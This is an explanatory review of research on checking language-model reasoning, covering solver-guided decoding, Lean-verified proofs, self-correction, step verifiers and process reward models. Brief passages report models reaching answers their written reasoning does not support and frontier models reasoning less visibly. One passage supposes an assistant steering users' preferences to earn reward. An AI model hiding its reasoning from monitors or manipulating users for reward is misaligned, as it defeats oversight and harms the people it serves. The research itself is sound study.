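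The model first translates the assumptions and the goal into formal notation. Whenever it begins an inference, a theorem-proving program called Peano lists every conclusion that follows in one step from the assumptions and earlier conclusions. The decoder then blocks any token that does not fit an item on the list. The model chooses among the valid conclusions according to its own probabilities and restates its choice in ordinary language. Given that every metal conducts electricity and that copper is a metal, the model can infer that copper conducts electricity but not that copper is magnetic.

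With LogicGuide, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo were nearly perfect on PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles that often use invented or false rules. On ProofWriter, another set of logic puzzles, their accuracy rose from chance level to about 80%. LLaMA-13B did worse on ProofWriter with LogicGuide than without it, because it often translated the same word in different ways.

The model can make one valid inference after another and still not reach the goal. GPT-3.5 Turbo also sometimes rejected certified conclusions. In one puzzle with odd rules, it correctly derived that Sam, a snake, was a sheep, then stopped because it treated this as a contradiction.

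The certified solutions also made better training data. Poesia and colleagues trained LLaMA-13B on its own solutions to PrOntoQA problems. Training on unguided solutions with right answers brought no meaningful improvement, because the answers to true-or-false questions are easy to guess. Training on all guided solutions with right answers raised accuracy from 72% to 80%, and using only those with a certified answer raised it to as much as 86%.

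### Testing a step for contradiction

*LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lets the model write each step freely and checks it before the next one. It divides the step into its premises, any unstated background assumptions and its conclusion, and a language model translates these into logic. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together, then tests the premises and assumptions with the negation of the conclusion. If they cannot all be true, the conclusion follows from the premises and assumptions.

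For the copper example, the solver receives three formulas:

1. ∀*x* (Metal(*x*) → Conducts(*x*)): every metal conducts electricity.
2. Metal(copper): copper is a metal.
3. ¬Conducts(copper): copper does not conduct electricity, the negated conclusion.

Substituting copper for *x* in the first formula and combining the result with the second gives Conducts(copper), which contradicts the third, so the step is valid.

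Suppose the model generates this argument: every metal conducts electricity, graphite conducts electricity, and therefore graphite is a metal. The solver adds the formula that graphite is not a metal to the two premises and finds that all three statements can be true together, so the conclusion does not follow.

LogicTrack turns the result into a score for the step,

*S* = λ*F* + (1 − λ)*V*,

where λ sets the balance between the two parts. *V* is 1 if the conclusion follows and 0 if the premises contradict it or the solver cannot read the translation. If the solver establishes neither, *V* is a fraction between 0 and 1. By this rule, the graphite argument gets partial credit, because its premises do not rule out that graphite is a metal. *F* is 1 if the premises come from the problem, the background assumptions are acceptable and all of them can be true together. The last condition is necessary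 because contradictory premises would make any conclusion pass the solver's test. If a step's score or the average score so far is too low, the model receives an error report and rewrites the step.

LogicTrack is not a fully sound checker, because a judge decides which background assumptions are acceptable and an unproved step can pass on partial credit.

Hu and colleagues tested seven models on eight sets of reasoning problems. They report improvements in 133 of 168 comparisons, but two of their three measures depend on how many steps pass the solver, which is what the search tries to increase. Accuracy on final answers rose in 29 of the 56 combinations of model and problem set, fell in 18 and stayed the same in nine. The results on SARA, a set of questions about US tax law, show how much models varied:

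| | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy with LogicTrack (%) | Unverified steps before (%) | Unverified steps with LogicTrack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.3 | 73.2 | 32.6 | 10.8 |
| GPT-5-nano | 59.9 | 68.8 | 37.7 | 20.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.9 | 63.6 | 39.1 | 9.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 77.9 | 77.2 | 55.0 | 68.4 |

The solver's verdicts were not essential to the gains in accuracy. Using only *F*, which relies heavily on the judge, raised accuracy on SARA by 10.7 points for GPT-4o-mini and 11.0 for Llama. Using only *V* raised it by 12.9 and 9.6 points, respectively. The solver's verdicts mattered much more for the share of steps that passed verification.

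### Proofs that people have not yet understood

The strongest recent support for sound checkers comes from mathematics. In the proof language Lean, a proof is written as computer code. A program checks that every step follows from axioms, definitions and earlier results, regardless of who or what wrote the proof.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results produced by an internal model, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) explains that the conjecture concerns a problem in which many constraints must hold at once. The conjecture is, roughly, that this problem can be extremely hard even when a poor approximation is acceptable.

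Lean verified the proof before anyone understood it. In *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, describes the paper as impossible to read without AI help and its central construction as completely new. A trained model such as DeepSeekMath-V2 can also judge a proof written in ordinary language, but its approval would be a much weaker reason to believe an argument that no expert could yet follow.

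Some of the 372 results have no Lean version. According to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), OpenAI warns in its notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Later that month, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how quickly computers can solve certain hard problems. It released a paper and a Lean version, which outside researchers were still examining in late October.

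### Where the guarantee ends

Most questions have no sound checker. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), Kambhampati accepts that nobody can write one for tasks that rely on tacit knowledge, such as improving an essay. For real-world plans, Stechly and colleagues suggest combining several partial critics and treating their agreement as verification. This may work well, but it lacks the guarantee of correctness that was the main argument for an outside checker.

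Even when a checker exists, a person or program usually has to translate the problem into a form it can process. Peano can guarantee that an inference follows from the formal assumptions, but not that these assumptions mean the same as the original sentences. Poesia and colleagues found that models using LogicGuide formally derived a wrong answer in 1.6% of solutions, mostly because they had left out a "not" in translation. LogicTrack requests a new translation when the solver cannot parse the first one, but this does not catch a formula that parses correctly and has the wrong meaning.

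Translation errors more often stop the program from verifying a correct argument than lead it to accept a false one. If a model writes "sees" in one formula and "see" in another, the program treats them as unrelated and cannot connect the two. When models using LogicGuide ran out of valid inferences, they declined to answer 78% of the time. Some steps that LogicTrack could not verify may likewise be sound reasoning that the model translated badly.

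A proof can also be valid but prove the wrong theorem. In Lean, for instance, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0 is true for them. Someone who meant ordinary subtraction but declared the numbers as natural could get a correct proof of something they did not intend. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) makes the same point in discussing the Exponential Time Hypothesis, noting that people still have to check the formal statement of a machine-checked result. The statement is usually much shorter than the proof, but people also have to check the definitions it depends on.

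## Can a model find the mistakes in its own reasoning?

Several early papers reported that a language model could review its answer, notice mistakes and correct them. Two studies in 2023 disputed this. One found that the reported improvements had depended on outside help. The other found that models could often correct a mistake if told where it was, but often failed to find it themselves. Models have improved a lot since then, so the studies' exact figures are mostly of historical interest, but later research still builds on both findings.

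### Self-correction without an answer key

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, repeated experiments in which self-correction had seemed to work. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer, then answered again with the review in its prompt, for up to two rounds. In the original experiments, the process stopped as soon as an answer matched the answer key, so the model never had the chance to spoil a right answer. Huang and colleagues ran the procedure with and without this help. The percentages of right answers were:

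| | First answer | After review, with answer key | After two reviews, without answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

Every score rose with the answer key and fell without it. The key alone could explain most of GPT-3.5's gain on CommonsenseQA. Each question has five choices, so guessing among the untried options would fix half of the wrong answers in two rounds and raise accuracy to about 88%.

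When GPT-3.5 reviewed its answers to GSM8K problems without being told which were correct, it kept its first answer 74.7% of the time. When it did change an answer, it more often changed a right one to a wrong one than the reverse. The effect of review also depended on the wording of the prompt. One round lowered Llama-2's accuracy on GSM8K from 62.0% to 43.5% with one prompt and to 58.0% with another. None of the three prompts the researchers tried on Llama-2 raised its accuracy.

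Huang and colleagues found two other problems with earlier claims about self-correction. First, some comparisons gave self-correction more computation than the alternative. When three copies of GPT-3.5 read and revised one another's answers, they scored 83.0% on GSM8K using nine responses per problem, while a majority vote over nine independent responses scored 88.2%. Second, some experiments started from a poor prompt. An earlier paper had reported that self-correction raised scores on CommonGen-Hard, a test of writing under constraints, from 44.0% to 67.0%, but its review prompt explained the task better than its first prompt did. When Huang and colleagues wrote a clearer first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8% and revision lowered the score to 75.1%.

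These experiments tested only general requests to review an answer, so other checking procedures might work better. Step-by-step checks, for example, helped GPT-4 on one of Stechly and colleagues' puzzles.

### Finding a mistake and repairing it

Self-correction can fail because the model doesn't find the mistake or because it can't repair it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues tested these two abilities separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023). They collected 2,186 chains of thought that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five simple tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically and keeping track of objects as people swap them. In one chain, the model had to sort four words and left out "hypochlorite" when it combined two partial lists. For four of the tasks, people without special expertise marked the first mistake in each chain, and they agreed almost perfectly.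 A program marked most of the chains for the fifth task.

GPT-4, the best model at finding mistakes, identified the exact step containing the mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, in 52.9% of cases. Its results depended heavily on the task and the prompt. When it reasoned about each step before judging it, it was right on 90.7% of the object-tracking chains but only 10.3% of the logical deduction chains. Prompts that required more output per chain produced more false alarms, probably because each additional judgment was another chance to report a mistake.

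To test whether PaLM 2 could correct its mistakes, Tyen and colleagues told it where the first one was. The model discarded that step, sampled up to eight replacements until one differed from the original, and continued from there. As a control, they repeated the procedure from a randomly chosen step. The table gives PaLM 2's results in percent, with the prompt that worked best for finding mistakes in each task. The last two columns cover only chains that had ended in a wrong answer.

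| | Found the first mistake | Fixed the answer, given the location | Fixed the answer, random location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 16.3 | 23.5 | 11.8 |
| Tracking objects | 55.7 | 43.9 | 20.4 |
| Logical deduction | 38.0 | 36.9 | 21.6 |
| Arithmetic | 23.7 | 18.0 | 10.6 |
| Closing brackets | 17.9 | 18.1 | 5.2 |

Repair was much more successful when PaLM 2 was given the location of the mistake, which supports the claim that finding mistakes was a bottleneck. But it wasn't the only one, because most wrong answers stayed wrong even then. PaLM 2 had only one new attempt at each, and a later step could also go wrong.

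Repair can also make an accurate model worse. A chain can contain a mistake and still reach the right answer, and replacing the mistaken step may make the answer wrong. On object tracking, this happened to three of the 45 chains with right answers (6.7%). Tyen and colleagues calculate that the procedure would raise accuracy to 68.6% for a model that starts at 50%, but lower it to 92.8% for one that starts at 99%. The estimate of the damage is rough because the sample is small.

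The researchers then simulated less reliable ways of finding mistakes. On most tasks, the gains began to exceed the losses when the location was right about 60% to 70% of the time. For each of the five tasks, they also trained a small classifier on the other four and tested it on the remaining one. The classifiers found mistakes better than the much larger PaLM 2 model on four of the five tasks, but their best accuracy was 37.7%, well below that threshold.

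### How much a check improves the answers

A verifier that accepts everything can be right most of the time without improving anything. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, therefore measure verifier gain:

gain = precision − solver accuracy.

Precision is the share of accepted solutions that are right. It estimates the accuracy of a system that keeps sampling solutions until the verifier accepts one, so the gain estimates how much the verifier improves accuracy.

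Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and the verifier accepts 90% of its correct solutions. Out of 100 solutions, the verifier accepts 54 of the 60 correct ones. If it also accepts 12 of the 40 wrong ones (30%), its precision is 54/66, or 82%, a gain of about 22 points over the model's 60% accuracy. If it accepts 32 of the wrong ones (80%), precision falls to 54/86, or 63%, and the gain is only about 3 points.

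The estimate is exact only when all problems are equally hard, because sampling again does not help on a problem the model can never solve. Lu and colleagues tested it by having 12 models judge their own and one another's solutions, with up to ten attempts per problem. Pairs of solver and judge with a higher estimated gain improved more, and the estimate was more accurate with ten attempts than with three.

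The full study covers 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and nine tasks, including mathematics, Sudoku and factual questions. Models gained least from checking their own solutions, somewhat more when another model from the same family checked them, and most when the checker came from a different family. Models that were better at solving the tasks did not gain more from self-checks, and they tended to accept more of the wrong solutions that they or other models in their family had written.

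Training to reason increased this difference. It raised the average solving accuracy of Qwen3 models by 35.4 points and made them better at checking other families' solutions, but they gained less from checking their own.

Lu and colleagues suggest that the strongest models already do much of the checking while solving the problem, which leaves fewer mistakes for a second check to find. They found phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions, 73% of solutions from DeepSeek's models, and only 1% to 2% of solutions from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because a model can write "let me check" without checking anything.

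Another possible reason is that verifiers favour reasoning like their own. When Lu and colleagues compared pairs of different models, verifiers accepted more wrong solutions from models whose solutions resembled the verifiers' own.

The comparison probably overstates the disadvantage of self-checks for strong models. A model that is right 90% of the time can gain at most ten points from checking itself, while the figures for checks across model families include weaker solvers with much more room to improve. A strong model's remaining mistakes are also likely to be on problems that are hard for it to judge.

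The benefit of checking also depends on the task. It was greater for mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than for factual questions. A model can test a completed Sudoku grid against the rules, but it generally needs to know a fact already in order to check it.

### Finding wrong steps in difficult solutions

A verifier can correctly judge a whole solution to be wrong without finding the actual mistake. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model can find the first error, and the Qwen team used it to evaluate its process reward models. It contains 3,400 solutions by 12 open models to problems ranging from grade-school to olympiad level. Up to five experts reviewed each solution, and three had to agree on the first error. The researchers discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which the experts could not agree.

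Some solutions reached the right answer despite faulty reasoning. The experts found an error in 3.5% of the solutions with right answers on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH.

ProcessBench also showed that models were quickly getting better at finding mistakes. With only a prompt, Llama-3.1-8B had an F1 score of 5.1 and GPT-4o had 61.9, while the thinking model o1-mini had 87.9. These scores measure how well a model finds other models' mistakes, since neither GPT-4o nor o1-mini wrote any of the solutions.

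Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) made a much harder test, *Hard2Verify*. They collected 80 problems from recent olympiads and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve them. After removing unsuitable responses, they had 200 solutions with 1,860 steps. Annotators, most of them with advanced training in mathematics, spent more than 500 hours grading the steps and reviewing the grades. They marked 1,080 steps as correct and 780 as wrong.

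A step counts as wrong if it contains a mistake, lacks adequate justification or depends on an earlier wrong step. About 79% of the solutions are for open-ended problems, so a verifier usually cannot succeed by remembering the answer. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only four of its 72 solutions were correct throughout.

Pandit and colleagues tested 29 verifiers. The table gives F1 scores, calculated as in ProcessBench, on which random guessing would score 50:

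| | Judging every step | Finding the first error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.4 | 2.5 |

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the larger of the Qwen team's process reward models, scored 37.3, compared with 78.3 on ProcessBench. Possible causes of the drop are harder problems, mistakes that come from stronger models, and grading that rejects unjustified steps as well as false ones.

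Weak verifiers failed mainly by accepting nearly every step. Llama-3.3-70B's scores imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps but rejected only about 10% of the wrong ones. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, a stronger open model, accepted a step in which Gemini 2.5 Pro proved an equality at one point and then treated it as true everywhere.

Asking a model to judge every step often worked better than asking it to find the first error directly. Judging every step raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for finding the first error from 52.5 to 62.8 and GPT-5's from 69.7 to 75.7. Some weaker models did worse this way, including Seed-OSS-36B, which fell from 45.2 to 33.6.

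Longer analysis also helped. When gpt-oss-20B switched from low to high reasoning effort, its score for judging steps rose from 59.7 to 70.9, and gpt-oss-120B's rose from 61.5 to 74.6. But a majority vote over as many as 16 low-effort checks by gpt-oss-20B was hardly better than a single check. Pandit and colleagues suggest that a verifier needs time to follow the argument from one step to the next, which several short checks do not provide. Majority voting may also be partly responsible, since it discards a mistake that only a few checks catch.

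### Why a model can judge well and still gain little

Pandit and colleagues had each of the three models check its own solutions. On nearly all problems, the share of steps the model judged correctly was larger than the share it had solved correctly. They take this as a sign that verifying is easier than solving. Their result seems at first to conflict with Lu and colleagues' finding that self-checks add little.

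The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 steps right, then checks them all, accepting 57 of the right steps and rejecting 12 of the 40 wrong ones. It judged 69 steps correctly, nine more than it originally got right, but it still accepted 28 wrong steps. If these were whole solutions instead of steps, precision would be 57/85, or 67%, and the verifier gain, measured from the original 60%, would be only seven points.

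A model that accepted every one of its steps would judge exactly as many steps correctly as it had solved correctly. To do better, it only has to reject more wrong steps than right ones. Judging a step is also a yes-or-no question, so a model is much more likely to judge a step correctly by chance than to write a correct one by chance. Pandit and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that these models can find some of their own mistakes, but it doesn't show that they find most of them.

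The results on bias toward a model's own work are mixed. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of its own correct steps and 85.1% of GPT-5's. It also caught a smaller share of the mistakes in its own solutions than in the other two models' solutions. But GPT-5 had the same difficulty with Gemini's mistakes, so they may have been harder to find. Claude Sonnet 4's mistakes were the easiest for all three models to catch.

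*On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) studied whether more checking can overcome a model's errors about its own work. Two open models, Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B, each wrote 128 solutions per problem and scored them. Among all pairs of one right and one wrong solution, the ranking error is the share in which the wrong one scores at least as high.

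Let *p* be the chance that the model ranks a given pair wrongly when it repeats the whole scoring procedure. Then

*p* = *p*² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The first term, the squared bias, reflects consistent mistakes. The second, the variance, reflects verdicts that change from one run to the next. Suppose the model misranks one pair 10% of the time and another 90%. The average error is 50%, of which 41 percentage points are squared bias and 9 are variance. Averaging many scores may make the model rank the first pair correctly every time and the second wrongly every time. The variance is then zero, but the average error is still 50%.

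The experiments roughly followed this pattern. Variance generally kept falling with more computation, while bias fell at first and then levelled off. Buvanesh and colleagues estimate that bias would eventually account for 91% to 99% of the ranking error. In this respect, a model's errors about its own solutions are more like misunderstanding than carelessness, so asking the same question again would not correct most of them.

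Having a model score solutions side by side can help somewhat. It produced less bias than scoring each one alone, in line with Zhao and colleagues' results. Buvanesh and colleagues' method, SCORPIO, repeatedly divides the solutions into random groups of four and scores each group together. On competition mathematics and puzzles, its best accuracy was 2 to 7 points higher than that of the strongest earlier method. Even so, its accuracy across all the tests averaged 14.3 points below the share of problems for which the model had written at least one correct solution.

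### What newer models can find

Not all 2026 models score higher on Hard2Verify than their predecessors, partly because researchers have used different prompts. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) prompted several of them to list specific defects. The scores for judging steps were 83.9 for GPT-5.4, 73.7 for Claude Opus 4.6, 71.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 69.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 69.4 for the open model GLM-5.2. With Pandit and colleagues' original prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 85.3, almost the same as GPT-5 the year before.

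Gemini 3.1 Pro's score is well below the 83.1 that Pandit and colleagues reported for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the new prompt may explain much of the difference. Hard2Verify counts every step that depends on an earlier mistake as wrong, so a model that lists only the original mistake loses credit. Most of the steps Claude Opus 4.6 flagged were wrong (81.7%), but it flagged only 62.5% of all the wrong steps.

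Wang and colleagues' main result comes from repeated checks by three copies of gpt-oss-120b, which listed defects independently and then discussed them until they reached a consensus. A fourth copy directed the discussion without seeing the problem or the solution. The group scored 82.3, 13.0 points higher than its best single member. Three copies of Qwen3.6-27b rose by 11.8 points, to 72.5.

Independent checks by the same model often found different mistakes, so few mistakes had majority support. This helps explain why voting did not help in Pandit and colleagues' experiment. Across Wang and colleagues' six groups, a majority vote caught only 38% to 63% of the wrong steps. Combining all the reported mistakes gave most of the benefit of discussion, and did better than discussion in two groups. Repeated checks can therefore find more mistakes if the system keeps every mistake that any check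 reports.

A similar pattern appears in proofs. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi et al., 2026) compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four smaller open models on olympiad proofs that experts had graded. The average of each model's true positive and true negative rates ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models accepted flawed proofs at a rate 13.3 percentage points higher on average, but rejected correct proofs about as often as the larger models. The smaller models were also less likely to give the same verdict three times in a row.

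Naik and colleagues read the mistaken verdicts and found two common failures. Sometimes the model repeated the faulty argument and approved it. Other times it filled in a missing part of the proof without saying so, then judged the completed version. One of their prompts makes use of the second failure by telling the model to repair the proof and to reject the original if the repair is substantial.

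Different prompts found different mistakes. Across 12 prompts, GPT-OSS-120B identified nearly all of 140 known errors at least once, compared with 108 using the strictest prompt alone. However, some of these prompts were so strict that they rejected more than a third of correct proofs. For practical use, Naik and colleagues chose a more balanced set and accepted a proof if at least eight of 12 checks approved it. This raised Qwen3.5-35B's score on one set of proofs from 75.5% to 85.2%. The smaller models could apparently find many more mistakes than they did with a general prompt.

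Finding a mistake is useful only if it leads to a better answer. Wang and colleagues had a group of four other models check 1,920 solutions that Nemotron-3-Super had written for the 2026 AIME. The group flagged 372 of the 384 solutions with wrong answers, but also 505 of the 1,536 with right answers, some of which may have contained real flaws. Nemotron-3-Super then solved the flagged problems again. Overall accuracy rose from 80.0% to 86.2% when the model was given only the locations of the flagged steps, and to 88.5% when it was also given a description of each defect and its severity. The descriptions clearly helped, but the experiment did not test a second attempt without feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from simply trying again.

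### Signals inside the model

A model may detect a mistake without writing about it. Researchers look for signs of this in its hidden states, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each token. They usually train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether the reasoning is correct. An earlier study by Zhang and others trained probes on steps that commercial models had labelled, and found that hidden states contain information about correctness.

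Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, found signs that models can correct a mistake without saying so. They inserted an arithmetic mistake, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into the reasoning of four open thinking models and let them continue. In one example, the model's reasoning carried the mistake through to a conclusion of $20, but its final answer was the correct $18. On GSM8K problems, the three models based on DeepSeek-R1 recovered without saying so in 55% to 78% of cases, and corrected the mistake explicitly in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B corrected it explicitly in 42.7% of cases.

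The models might have memorised the answers, or they might have ignored the faulty reasoning and solved the problem again. Phan and colleagues tested the first possibility with new problems and the second by hiding the question while the models wrote their final answers. The models still made silent corrections in both tests.

Models were much worse at recovering from their own mistakes than from inserted ones. Without inserted errors, the 8-billion-parameter R1 model's reasoning reached a wrong conclusion on 17.5% of GSM8K problems. Its final answer was still right in about one in nine of those cases, or 1.9% of all problems. An inserted mistake often interrupts a solution the model could have completed correctly, while a natural mistake may reflect a gap in its abilities. Tests with inserted mistakes can therefore make self-correction look more reliable than it is.

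Phan and colleagues also found a way to strengthen the signal. They computed a "critique vector" by subtracting the average hidden states of ordinary runs from those of runs with a silent correction. Adding this vector to the hidden states while the model worked raised the share of mistakes it found on ProcessBench by about five percentage points. On GSM8K problems with inserted mistakes, adding the vector raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just over 50%. The vector therefore seems to have a causal effect on checking.

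The gains on ordinary problems were smaller. The vector raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GSM8K from 57.7% to 62.9%, but most other changes were below two points, apart from a few on the AIME, where a single problem is worth 3.3 points. The vector also sometimes made a model reject correct reasoning. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) uses hidden states in a similar way to control how strict a verifier is. With its method, Qwen3-8B did better on Hard2Verify than the larger Qwen3-14B, though it scored only 33.4.

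Hidden states are less informative about where a solution went wrong. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) studied wrong solutions by Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. As in Math-Shepherd, they sampled new continuations from many points in each solution. They used these to sort the failures into three groups: those on problems the model could hardly ever solve, those it could have recovered from at any point, and those in which a particular step ended its chance of recovery.

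A probe trained to predict whether the final answer was correct scored a correct solution higher than an incorrect one 81% of the time. A classifier that used only features of the text, such as how often the model wrote about checking, did so 77% of the time for the larger model and 78% for the smaller. Much of the probe's information was therefore also visible in the text.

The probe was least reliable when a single step had ruined the solution. For the larger model, it rated 81% of these solutions as more likely right than wrong, compared with 47% of solutions from which the model could still have recovered. Possibly the model does not detect the error and so continues with high confidence.

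No single probe located that step better than a rule that always guessed a late step based only on the solution's length. For the smaller model, Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe to find the step, but it did not beat the rule in any of ten runs. An average of five such probes did beat the rule, but only in one of two training setups. A system could use these signals to decide when to retry a problem, but they do not yet reliably identify which step to replace.

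## Does judging steps work better than judging whole solutions?

Whether judging steps works better than judging whole solutions depends on the goal. Researchers may want correct final answers, sound reasoning, or rewards for training a better generator. A method can serve one of these goals and fail at another, so results that seem to conflict may measure different things.

### Similar answers, different reasoning

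Uesato and colleagues made the first thorough comparison, using GSM8K and a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. They trained one generator to imitate the worked solutions in the training data, so it learned from every step. They trained another on those of its own solutions that reached the right answer, so it learned only from final answers, apart from five worked examples in its prompt.

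The researchers also trained two discriminators. The outcome reward model learned from the final answers of 96 sampled solutions per problem. The process reward model started as a copy of the outcome reward model, then learned from human labels on the steps of 1,560 solutions. Each system generated 96 solutions to each test problem and chose one by a plain vote or a vote weighted by a discriminator's scores. In the last three rows below, the generator also trained on solutions or steps that a discriminator had scored highly.

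| Generator learned from | Solution chosen with | Wrong final answers (%) | Faulty reasoning behind right answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Plain vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Worked solutions | Plain vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Worked solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Worked solutions | Process reward model | 14.1 | 3.5 |
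| Outcome model's scores | Outcome reward model | 13.8 | 5.5 |
| Worked solutions, then outcome model's scores | Outcome reward model | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| Worked solutions, then process model's scores | Process reward model | 12.9 | 3.8 |

With a plain vote, the two generators got nearly the same share of final answers right. Final-answer labels also take much less work to produce, at one to four tokens per question instead of hundreds, so anyone who cares only about answers would choose to train on them. But the generator trained on final answers used faulty reasoning for a far larger share of its right answers. The two error rates together imply that it got both the answer and the reasoning right on about 61% of problems, compared with 69% for the generator trained on worked solutions.

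One faulty solution answers a problem about how many face masks Tyrion uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly worked out that he uses six masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied by two to get 12, the right answer.

The figures for faulty reasoning are imprecise because the annotators often disagreed. The 19.8% is an average, which would be 7.9% if both annotators had to find a mistake and 31.7% if only one had to. The range for the 11.4% is 4.8% to 18.0%.

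This difference in reasoning came from how the generators learned, and the choice of discriminator mattered much less. When the generator that had learned from worked solutions used the process reward model instead of the outcome reward model, its two error rates fell by only 0.7 and 0.9 points. The outcome reward model had apparently learned to judge steps without any step labels. Its scores agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for the model than working out the final answer internally. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. Lightman and colleagues used the harder MATH dataset and far more step labels, and found that the process reward model clearly outperformed the outcome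 reward model.

Uesato and colleagues also give a safety argument for judging steps, though they did not test it. An assistant rewarded for its users' overall satisfaction could get more reward by steering them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people judge each action on its merits, later changes in the users' preferences do not affect the reward for that action. Judging reasoning steps requires the model to write them down, and the UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

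### What makes a step good

A step can be labeled good because it is valid or because it is likely to lead to the right answer. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), calls these two kinds of label "correctness" and "value". They differ in the following short solution to the problem of adding up the whole numbers from 1 to 100.

1. The numbers form 50 pairs, and each pair adds up to 100.
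2. The total is therefore 5,050.

The first step is false because each pair adds up to 101. The second step does not follow from the first, because 50 × 100 is 5,000. But 5,050 is the right answer, and a model trained on text that includes this famous sum may write it anyway. If eight out of ten continuations reach 5,050, the false first step has a value of 0.8.

Now suppose a solution starts with the true step 1 + 2 = 3, and the model goes on adding one number at a time. If it gets each addition right 98% of the time, it has only a 14% chance of completing the other 98 additions without a mistake. A discriminator trained on value is more useful to someone who wants the answer, even though it would prefer the false step. Someone who wants to rely on the argument would do better with a discriminator trained on correctness, which would prefer the true step.

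The two kinds of label often disagree. In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) sampled eight continuations from each step of the solutions in ProcessBench and compared the resulting labels with human experts' labels. The sampled labels misplaced the first error, or were wrong about whether there was one, 56.2% of the time when Llama-3.1-8B wrote the continuations and 51.8% of the time when Qwen2.5-Math-7B did. They tended to place the error too early when the problem was too hard for the model, and too late when the model could repair the mistake. Accounting for how often the model could solve each problem reduced the disagreement to 19.1% and 29.4%, respectively.

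### Rewarding progress

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that a step's reward should measure how much the step changes the chance of success. They measure this change with a second model, called the prover. If *Q*ₜ is the chance that the prover reaches the right answer from the first *t* steps, the progress made by step *t* is

*A*ₜ = *Q*ₜ − *Q*ₜ₋₁.

The step's full score is *B*ₜ + *αA*ₜ, where *B*ₜ is the generator's own chance of success after the step, *A*ₜ is the progress made by the step, and *α* is the weight given to progress.

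Suppose a beam search can keep only one of two partial solutions, and that the prover and the generator have the same chances of success. The latest step lowered the first solution's chance from 0.60 to 0.55 and raised the second's from 0.30 to 0.50. A search that ranks only by chance of success keeps the first. A search that also rewards progress, with *α* = 1, scores them 0.50 and 0.70 and keeps the second. The first is still slightly more likely to succeed, so the reason to keep the second is exploration. Setlur and colleagues argue that rewarding progress keeps promising new approaches in a small beam that would otherwise fill with solutions that started well.

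The prover should be neither too weak nor too strong. If it nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds, whichever step it continues from, nearly every step seems to make no progress. One suitable prover is the generator given *K* attempts, with a success counted if any of them is right. If a step raises the generator's chance of success from 0.1 to 0.2, the step's progress is 0.10 with one attempt, 0.25 with four and only 0.03 with 32. Four attempts also worked best in the experiments. In reinforcement learning, the generator cannot usefully be its own prover, because the standard algorithm already takes the generator's own progress into account.

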